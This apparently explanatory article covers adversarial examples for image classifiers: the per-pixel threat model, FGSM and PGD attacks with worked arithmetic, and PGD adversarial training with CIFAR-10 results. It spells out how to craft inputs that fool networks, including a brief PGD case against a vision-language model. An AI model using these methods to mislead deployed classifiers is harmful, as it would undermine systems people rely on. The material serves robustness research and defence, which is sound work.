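# Projected gradient descent attacks and adversarial training: what a per-pixel limit on the attacker covers and what it leaves out

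## Adversarial examples and the per-pixel limit on an attacker

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in photographs. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a picture that a neural network had labelled correctly. The picture looks the same, but the network now gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding such patterns. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains the network on the altered pictures. Both usually limit the change in each colour value of each pixel to a small fixed amount.

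### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and aeroplanes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, so it contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The network receives only these 3,072 numbers, written as a single list, x, and must identify the frog from patterns among them.

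A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual form, in which the network computes one raw score for each category and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The label is the category with the highest probability. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. The common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. For a picture of a frog, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "frog" a probability of 90%, and about 2.30 if it gives "frog" 10%.

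Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes this gradient, also computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is another list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and each is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image and raise the loss, leaving the weights fixed.

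### The discovery

Deliberate evasion is older than deep learning. In the early 2000s, spammers padded their messages with innocent words to get them past filters. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used gradients to choose what to change instead of guessing as spammers had. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without breaking the file, so their attacker could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. The researchers also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7, though the result looked only faintly like a 7.

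In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks for images and introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled every picture in one set "ostrich", though the average distortion was only 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps.

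Random noise is very unlikely to produce these changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large. The changes also carried over between networks, so the weakness could not come only from chance details of one training run. Examples made for one small network raised the error of another, with fewer units, to 20.3%, while larger random noise left that network's error at 0%.

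### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

An attacker with no restrictions could replace the frog with a photograph of a ship. A claim that a network is robust therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

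Attackers commonly have one of two goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. Most work on robustness assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's design and all its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues appeal to an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A network that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. White-box access also permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives as the reason for its popularity.

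Once the threat model is fixed, two numbers describe a network's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust networks, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows.

A CIFAR-10 image has about 10^3,780 permitted versions if each of its 3,072 values can stay the same or move up to eight steps either way. Checking them all is impossible, and calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the network misclassify more of them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to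 Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Under the same per-pixel limit, that network's accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. A robust accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless it is reported with both the attack and the per-pixel limit.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that clean accuracy also matters to security. An attacker can always submit ordinary images until the model makes a mistake, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this happen sooner.

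### The L-infinity ball

The per-pixel limit is the part of the threat model that says what the attacker may do. Write the change to the image as d, a list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to x. The L-infinity norm of d is the size of its largest entry, ignoring signs:

‖d‖∞ = max(|d₁|, |d₂|, …, |d₃₀₇₂|)

The L-infinity norm of the perturbation may not exceed a budget, epsilon (ε). The images that satisfy this limit form the L-infinity ball around x, which is shaped like a box because each value can vary independently between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Carlini and Wagner describe the limit as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change.

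The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the full range. A red value stored as 128 may range from 120 to 136. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but can only fall to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. For ImageNet, a much larger collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories, RobustBench uses 4/255, so 128 may range from 124 to 132. Ordinary networks misclassify images after much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, an ImageNet network, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which people cannot see.

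This limit is appealing partly because it is convenient. One number is enough to specify it, and anyone can check whether an attack has obeyed it. It is also easy to project onto, which means replacing an image outside the limit with the nearest permitted one. Any value outside its interval simply moves to the nearest end of that interval. Attacks that take many small steps project after each step, so the projection has to take little computation.

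The other reason is that the limit stands in for "looks the same". Mądry and colleagues say they chose the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had offered a stricter justification in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image with 8 bits per colour value discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every value moves by less than that. This is a good argument, but it only covers changes smaller than 1/255, and the CIFAR-10 limit is eight times as large. The 8/255 limit rests on the looser judgement that the correct label stays the same, and on the need for everyone to use the same figure. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the exact value matters less than keeping it fixed across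 studies.

The per-pixel limit allows some changes that people can see and rules out some that they would hardly notice. Noise within the limit can be visible on a smooth, even surface, while shifting the whole picture by one pixel usually exceeds the limit by a wide margin. Gilmer and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They found more than fifty papers on defences that limited the attacker by a norm of this general kind, then looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over instead of altering it undetectably.

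Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is highly limited, but defend it as a minimum. A network that fails under the per-pixel limit will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, but a network that passes may still fail against that attacker. This interpretation seems right, and it makes a low robust accuracy much easier to interpret than a high one.

### The linear argument and the fast gradient sign method

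It is not obvious why changes this small should matter at all. The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave needs nothing more complicated than a weighted sum. Suppose a model decides between "frog" and "not frog" by multiplying each of the n values in the image by a weight and adding up the results, which gives the score w·x, and answers "frog" when the score is positive. After the attacker adds d, the score is

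w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d

so the whole effect of the attack is w·d, the sum of the terms wᵢdᵢ. No entry of d may be larger than ε in size, so no term can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when dᵢ is ε with the same sign as wᵢ. The limit treats every value separately, so the attacker can do this for all of them at once:

largest w·d = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × (average size of a weight)

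A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the model's weights average 0.02 in size and the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, or eight steps out of 255, the score can rise or fall by at most 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.02, or about 1.93. If the model turns its score into a probability with the standard logistic function, an image that scores 1 is a frog with probability 73%. The attack can lower that score to −0.93, which reduces the probability to 28%.

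Random noise of the same size has almost no effect here. If every weight has size 0.02 and the signs of d are random, the typical shift is about 0.035, some 55 times smaller than the attack's, because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The attack chooses the signs so that thousands of tiny contributions add up in the same direction. Larger images have more input values, and therefore more contributions, so they are easier to attack under the same ε unless the weights are correspondingly smaller.

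A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image its loss behaves roughly like one. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then for a small change the loss at x + d is approximately the loss at x plus g·d. That is the same problem with g in place of w, and it has the same solution:

adversarial image = x + ε × sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker moves every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, then clips the result to the valid range from 0 to 1. The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

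For a logistic model with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These experiments used an ε of 0.25, which is about 64 steps out of 255 and easily visible. They justified this large limit by arguing that each pixel in these images in effect records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

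FGSM's success does not prove that linearity explains why networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network is close to linear between an image and its FGSM version, and found more bends along that path than along random ones. This is evidence against linearity as the full explanation. It matters less for FGSM as an attack, which only needs the gradient at the original image to be a fair guide to what happens a distance ε away. Where the gradient is a poor guide, an attacker does better to take smaller steps and recompute it after each one.

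### Early and late layers

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, which process an image in a series of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch a few pixels wide. After training, these filters typically respond to edges at particular angles and to patches of colour. Later layers combine those responses over increasingly wide areas, so the middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, and the layers nearest the output respond to whole objects. Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a unit in the upper layers had subject matter in common. The same was true of random combinations of units, which suggests that the layer as a whole represents meaning, rather than its individual units.

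A change within the per-pixel limit enters the first layer as a faint pattern spread over the picture, and it alters the label only if its effect reaches the last layer. A network might resist such changes because its later layers have learned to represent objects more stably, or because its early layers have learned to filter out faint patterns while the later layers remain as fragile as before. Robust accuracy would be high in either case, but only the first would give much reason to expect protection against a change that the early layers let through. High robust accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which of the two a network has learned.

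## How the projected gradient descent attack works

PGD replaces the single full-sized step of FGSM with many small steps, and recomputes the gradient after each one. The attacker looks for the image inside the L-infinity ball that gives the highest network loss. The method is called "descent" because people in optimisation usually state problems as minimisations, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

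### The update rule

If xᵗ is the image after t steps, the next image is

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α × sign(gᵗ))

where gᵗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, computed at xᵗ, and α is the step size, usually a fraction of ε.

PGD uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as FGSM, with α in place of ε as the most that any value may move in one step. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), defines the step as the permitted move that agrees best with the gradient. Using only the sign also makes α easier to choose, because the size of the gradient no longer matters. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and a step proportional to it would hardly change the image. A signed step is always the same size, which is a drawback near a maximum,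 where a step proportional to the gradient would often shrink as the slope flattened.

The clip is the projection. On the scale from 0 to 255, take ε = 8, α = 2 and a value that starts at 128. Four upward steps bring it to its limit of 136, a fifth would bring it to 138, and the clip returns it to 136. It stays there for as long as the gradient points upward, and drops to 134 if the gradient changes sign. The same clip keeps the value between 0 and 255:

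new value = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, proposed value))

This formula comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which introduced almost the same attack, called the basic iterative method, a year before Mądry and colleagues used it under the name PGD. The basic iterative method starts from the unaltered image, whereas PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. Carlini and colleagues consider the two so alike that running both adds little to an evaluation. Kurakin and colleagues compared their method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the network Inception v3. Their method fooled the network more often for every ε below 48. It also made finer changes, while FGSM with a large ε obscured the picture with noise.

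The rule above is for an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct label. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the label they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability, because ImageNet has so many similar categories that an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. An untargeted attack has the easier goal, but it lowers the probability of the correct label without aiming for any particular replacement. Carlini and colleagues note that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better.

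The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Move every value by α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip every value to within ε of its original and to the valid range.
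5. If the network now gives a wrong label, keep the image and stop. Otherwise keep it only if its loss is the highest so far.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then begin again from a new random point, for as many restarts as the budget allows.

### A worked example

Three numbers are enough to show how this behaves. Suppose an image has only three values, the attacker may change each by up to 1 in either direction, and the loss rises and falls with

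f = d₃ + d₁ + d₂ − 3 × max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 0.6)

Raising d₃ always increases f. Raising d₁ or d₂ increases f until their sum reaches 0.6, after which each further unit adds 1 to f but subtracts 3. The attacker maximizes f by setting d₃ to 1 and making d₁ and d₂ add up to 0.6, which gives f = 1.6.

With no change to the image, f is 0 and all three gradients are positive. FGSM therefore moves straight to (1, 1, 1), where f = 3 − 3 × 1.4 = −1.2. The attack has made the loss lower than on the unaltered image. The gradients were correct where FGSM measured them, but those for d₁ and d₂ change sign less than a third of the way to (1, 1, 1).

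PGD with steps of 0.25, started from zero so that the arithmetic is easy to follow, does better:

| Step | d₁ and d₂ (each) | d₃ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 (clipped from 1.25) | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

The second step overshoots the ridge at 0.6, taking d₁ + d₂ from 0.5 to 1, and f falls from 0.75 to 0.3. The gradient for d₁ and d₂ is negative there, so the third step brings them back. From then on each alternates between 0.25 and 0.5, so their sum keeps crossing the ridge, while d₃ increases until the clip stops it. After the fifth step, f alternates between 0.8 and 1.5 however long the attack runs.

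An attacker who takes the last image therefore gets 1.5 after eleven steps and only 0.8 after ten. If the network gives a wrong label whenever f is above 1, the ten-step attack succeeds at steps 3, 5, 7 and 9 but returns an image that the network classifies correctly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. This error always makes a network look more robust than it is. Keeping the best image found along the way, the fifth item in the list above, fixes it. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise counts an image as robust only if no step of any restart fooled the network.

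### Step size and number of steps

Keeping the best image still leaves a gap between 1.5 and 1.6, and closing it takes a smaller step. Restarting from the best point with a step of 0.125 gives 1.3, which is no improvement, but a step of 0.0625 gives 1.55. Using small steps from the start would also get closer to the ridge, but it would take longer. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size as a weakness of standard PGD because it does not guarantee convergence even on simple problems. They designed a version that halves the step when progress stalls. Among the fixed-step attacks they tried, a step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

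With steps of size α, a pixel value needs at least ε/α steps to reach the limit from its original setting, and twice as many from the opposite limit. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took ten steps for an ε of 8, two more than needed to reach the limit from the original setting. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a typical recent set-up, with 20 steps of ε/4 and three random starts, to attack small networks trained on pictures of clothing, and kept the worst result for each image. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

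Twenty steps are not enough for every network. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks with an ε of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. This check is sensible, but the attack in the worked example would pass it without reaching the optimum, because it finds 1.5 after both ten and twenty steps. Croce and Hein also found that the loss in real networks plateaued after a few steps when the step size stayed the same. The number of steps alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack's strength.

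Carlini and colleagues also suggest checking an attack by raising ε. Every image permitted under a small limit is also permitted under a larger one, so a competent attack should never do worse with a larger limit. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD on two models that answer questions about pictures, with 5 to 30 steps depending on ε. Llama 3.2 Vision answered 42.8% of 500 questions correctly on unaltered pictures, 32.4% with an ε of 4/255, and 37.4% with an ε of 128/255. They interpret the lack of further decline as a sign that the model is less sensitive to larger changes. Sampling error could explain some of the rise, but a limit 32 times as large should have let the attack reduce accuracy much further. It is at least as likely that the attack failed to make use of the larger limit.

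### Stopping when the attack goes in circles

In the worked example, the image after step 6 is identical to the image after step 4. PGD computes each step from the current image alone, so it takes the same step whenever it reaches the same image. Once it returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same loop, and if no image in that loop fools the network, more steps won't help. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to decide when to stop. Its program stores a short numerical fingerprint of every change it has tried and stops attacking the image when a fingerprint recurs.

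Loops are common for two reasons. First, when PGD starts at the original image and uses a fixed step of ε/4, each colour value can differ from the original by only nine amounts, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. Second, when a network resists the attack, the nearest maximum of the loss often lies outside the ball. PGD steps towards it, clipping returns the image to the boundary, and the image alternates between two points on either side of the best permitted one. In the example, d₃ stays at its limit while d₁ and d₂ move back and forth. Doldo and colleagues found loops of two images and longer loops, all on the boundary.

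They tested the rule on twelve robust networks from RobustBench, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was the same with and without it, as the argument predicts. On four of five ImageNet networks, the total number of steps fell by 90% to 92% (on one, from 29.4 million to 2.6 million), and on the fifth by 42%. The total fell by more than 95% on two of three CIFAR-10 networks and by 46% on the third. On the four networks for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it fell by about 96% on two and by less than 2% on the other two. On those last two, PGD ran for an average of 983 steps on the images it could not break, so the rule could cut almost nothing, and checking for loops made the attack very slightly slower.

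The saved steps all come from images that withstand the attack. The median successful attack took only two or three steps on each of the twelve networks, so standard PGD uses nearly all its computation on images where it fails. An attacker can use the saved steps for new random starts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR networks with a budget of 500 steps per image, and it lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point.

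### Random starts

A random start changes which images PGD can reach. If the worked example starts with d₁ at 0.08 and the other two values at zero, the same steps of 0.25 reach different points, and the fifth gives 1.58 instead of 1.5. In a real network there may also be many separate peaks, and the starting point determines which one PGD climbs.

The effect of restarts varies from one network to another. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and attacked it with an ε of 0.3. A single run of 40 steps left its accuracy at 93.2%. Increasing the run to 100 steps lowered this to 91.8%, running 40 steps from each of 20 random starts lowered it to 90.4%, and doing both lowered it to 89.3%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to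 57.2% when the attack grew to 100 steps without restarts. An outside evaluator then measured 52.9% using 100 steps and 1,000 random starts. That evaluation covered only 1,000 test images, for which the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starts.

### The loss landscape

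Mądry and colleagues wanted to know whether PGD gets close to the highest loss in the ball or only reaches a nearby local maximum. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima, and earlier researchers had assumed that maximising it was hopeless, which was one reason they settled for one-step approximations such as FGSM. For five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, the group started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image, ran it from each point until the loss stopped rising, and recorded the final loss. They did this for both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on PGD images.

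For any one image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, but the runs ended in different places. Two end points were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, which is about 40% of the distance between opposite corners. The directions from the original image to the end points were close to perpendicular to each other. The loss was lower in the middle of the straight line between two end points, so they were separate peaks, although even the lowest loss on the line was well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

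The loss seems to have many local maxima of nearly equal value. If so, it matters little which one PGD reaches, which would explain how a simple uphill search can do well on a problem that looks intractable.

### The "universal first-order adversary"

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that learns about the network only through gradients of the loss, will find significantly higher peaks than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If the conjecture is true, a network that resists PGD resists every first-order attack, including those nobody has invented yet. They compared this to modern cryptography, where security guarantees cover only attackers with a realistic amount of computing power. They considered an attacker limited to gradients realistic because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning uses gradients.

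If the conjecture is true, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand many other attacks, which is a reason to train on PGD images in particular. The paper's results offered some support. The CIFAR-10 network that had 45.8% accuracy against twenty-step PGD had 46.8% against a slightly weaker attack, which used a different loss function taken from Carlini and Wagner.

However, Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks may exist where PGD does not find them. With 100,000 starts, a peak reached from only one start in a million would go unnoticed about nine times out of ten. The region leading to it could still be wide, because in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a box 99.5% as wide as the ball in every direction has less than a millionth of its volume. The conjecture allows for such peaks and claims only that gradient-based attackers will not find them.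 That claim covers all future gradient-based methods, so repeated runs of one method cannot establish it.

Two perturbed versions of an image can have similar losses but get different labels. If the network only just classifies the image correctly, a small difference in loss determines whether the attack succeeds. So 20 or 1,000 restarts can lower robust accuracy by several percentage points, even though the maximum losses they reach are nearly equal.

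The experiment also covered only ten images, a few networks and one loss function. Its results don't cover networks whose gradients are misleading or close to zero, where PGD may stop far below the real peaks in the loss, or attacks that don't use gradients. Later researchers tested the conjecture with stronger attacks, and the gap between those results and PGD's depended on the dataset. Doldo and colleagues compared fixed-step PGD with the set of attacks that RobustBench uses. They found that the two robust accuracy measurements were within one percentage point of each other on four of five ImageNet networks, within three on CIFAR-10 and within seven on CIFAR-100.

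## The 2017 CIFAR-10 network trained against the attack

If PGD comes close to finding the worst image in the ball, a defender can train a network on the images it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already added FGSM images to their training data. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images instead. Under a twenty-step attack, this network classified almost half of the test images correctly, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design classified almost none correctly.

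### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images low. Write θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss on image x. Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise a different quantity:

ρ(θ) = average over images of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The objective is to find the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has replaced every image with the worst permitted version of itself. The attack is the inner maximisation, which PGD tries to solve by changing the image while the weights stay fixed. Training is the outer minimisation, which changes the weights while the attacked images stay fixed. Each change to the weights also changes which versions of the images are worst, so the two parts have to alternate.

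The statistician Abraham Wald studied objectives of this kind in the 1930s and 1940s, and three groups applied one to neural networks in 2015. All three mainly treated the loss as linear and took a single step, much as FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues used PGD because their experiments suggested it came much closer to the real maximum of the loss.

When a network mislabels an image, some wrong label has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most 50% and the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss anywhere in the ball around an image is below 0.69, no permitted change can make the network mislabel that image. The objective, ρ, is the average of these highest losses. If ρ were 0.02, at most 3% of images (0.02 ÷ 0.69) could have an adversarial example within the limit. This would hold against every attack,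 including those that ignore gradients and those not yet invented. It would not cover changes larger than ε, or images of a different kind from those in the average.

### Danskin's theorem

To lower ρ by gradient descent, the trainer needs its gradient with respect to the weights. This looks difficult, because adjusting the weights also moves the worst image, and the gradient ought to take that movement into account. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 removes the difficulty. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the worst image, with that image held fixed:

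gradient of ρ = gradient of L(θ, x + d*, y) with respect to θ

Here d* is the worst permitted change to a single image x. So the trainer can attack the image and run backpropagation on the result as if it were an ordinary training image. For many images, the trainer averages these gradients.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker has only two permitted changes, A and B, and the network has two weights, u and v. The loss is u + 2v under A and u − 2v under B. At u = 3 and v = 0.5, the losses are 4 and 2, so A is the worst change. The gradient of the loss under A is 1 for u and 2 for v. The trainer subtracts 0.1 times that gradient from the weights, which lowers u to 2.9 and v to 0.3. The losses become 3.5 and 2.3, so the worst-case loss falls from 4 to 3.5. The trainer could ignore B because the step was small enough to leave A as the worst change.

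The theorem requires the true maximum and a loss that is smooth in the weights. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds. Their network uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the slope jumps where a value crosses zero. It also uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and has similar kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a vanishing share of all possible settings, so training will practically never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that such networks strictly need a more general version of the theorem, but this gap seems minor.

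The other gap is more serious, because PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which PGD's image is the worst one. A training step based on that image lowers the worst-case loss within the region, but the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes that the theorem does not strictly apply, although the training works in practice against the kind of change it uses. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out that a poor solution to the inner maximization can also produce a gradient of zero, which leaves the weights unchanged.

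*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), by Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, identified a mistake in the 2017 paper that matters even when the attack is perfect. The 2017 paper had used Danskin's theorem to conclude that a step against the gradient at any worst image lowers the worst-case loss, as long as the gradient is not zero. This can fail when two changes tie for worst. In the example above, suppose u = 3 and v = 0, so that A and B both give a loss of 3. The same step based on A lowers u to 2.9 and v to −0.2. The loss under A falls to 2.5, but the loss under B rises to 3.3, which becomes the new worst case. A smaller step would still raise the worst-case loss, but by less. Lowering u alone would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example,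 since making a network less sensitive to one may make it more sensitive to others.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same trouble at ordinary step sizes. They are probably common, because PGD runs on one image ended at many separate peaks of almost equal loss. Latorre and colleagues designed a method that chooses the weight step from several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But standard PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling the values inside a network, and the researchers write that current theory cannot explain this. Danskin's theorem therefore motivates adversarial training but does not prove that it works, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

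### The training loop and its cost

The loop itself is short:

1. Take a batch of training images, each shifted and mirrored at random, as in ordinary training.
2. Run PGD on every image in the batch from a random start, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
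5. Discard the attacked images and begin again with the next batch.

The fifth step matters because the attack has to adapt as the network's weights change. Images that raised the loss under earlier weights may not raise it under the current ones, and a network trained on a fixed set of these images could just memorize them.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a residual network, a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They made most of its layers ten times as wide, with 16, 160, 320 and 640 filters from the early layers to the late ones. The attacker had an ε of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and took seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps can move a colour value by up to 14, which is more than the 8 needed to reach the limit from the original value and slightly less than the 16 needed to cross from one limit to the other.

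Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. Each PGD step needs another pair of passes, so seven steps and one weight update take eight pairs, or eight times the computation. In general, an attack with K steps multiplies the computation by K + 1. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report 5,418 minutes (nearly four days) for the seven-step recipe and 780 minutes (13 hours) for ordinary training, a ratio of about seven. For adversarial training on ImageNet, where the images are much larger and more numerous, one group had used 128 graphics processors.

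Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all the extra computation. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the image, so their method updates both at once. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, so that the change to each image builds up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The network scored 46.8% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the 2017 network, and 86.0% on unaltered images, compared with 87.3%. *Fast is better than free* (2020) then reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes by combining FGSM with a faster training schedule. Training on a one-step attack like FGSM needs care, however, because the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained on FGSM images scored 0% against PGD.

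### Accuracy under attack

Mądry and colleagues trained a narrow and a wide version of the network, each with and without PGD, and tested every resulting network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attacks were white-box, with an ε of 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
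| Narrow, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the twenty-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The trained network's accuracy was 4.2 points higher under the seven-step attack used in training than under the twenty-step attack. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

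The figure stayed about the same when others used stronger attacks on the same network. Shafahi and colleagues measured 45.8% with twenty steps, 45.5% with twenty steps and ten random restarts, and 45.3% with a hundred steps.

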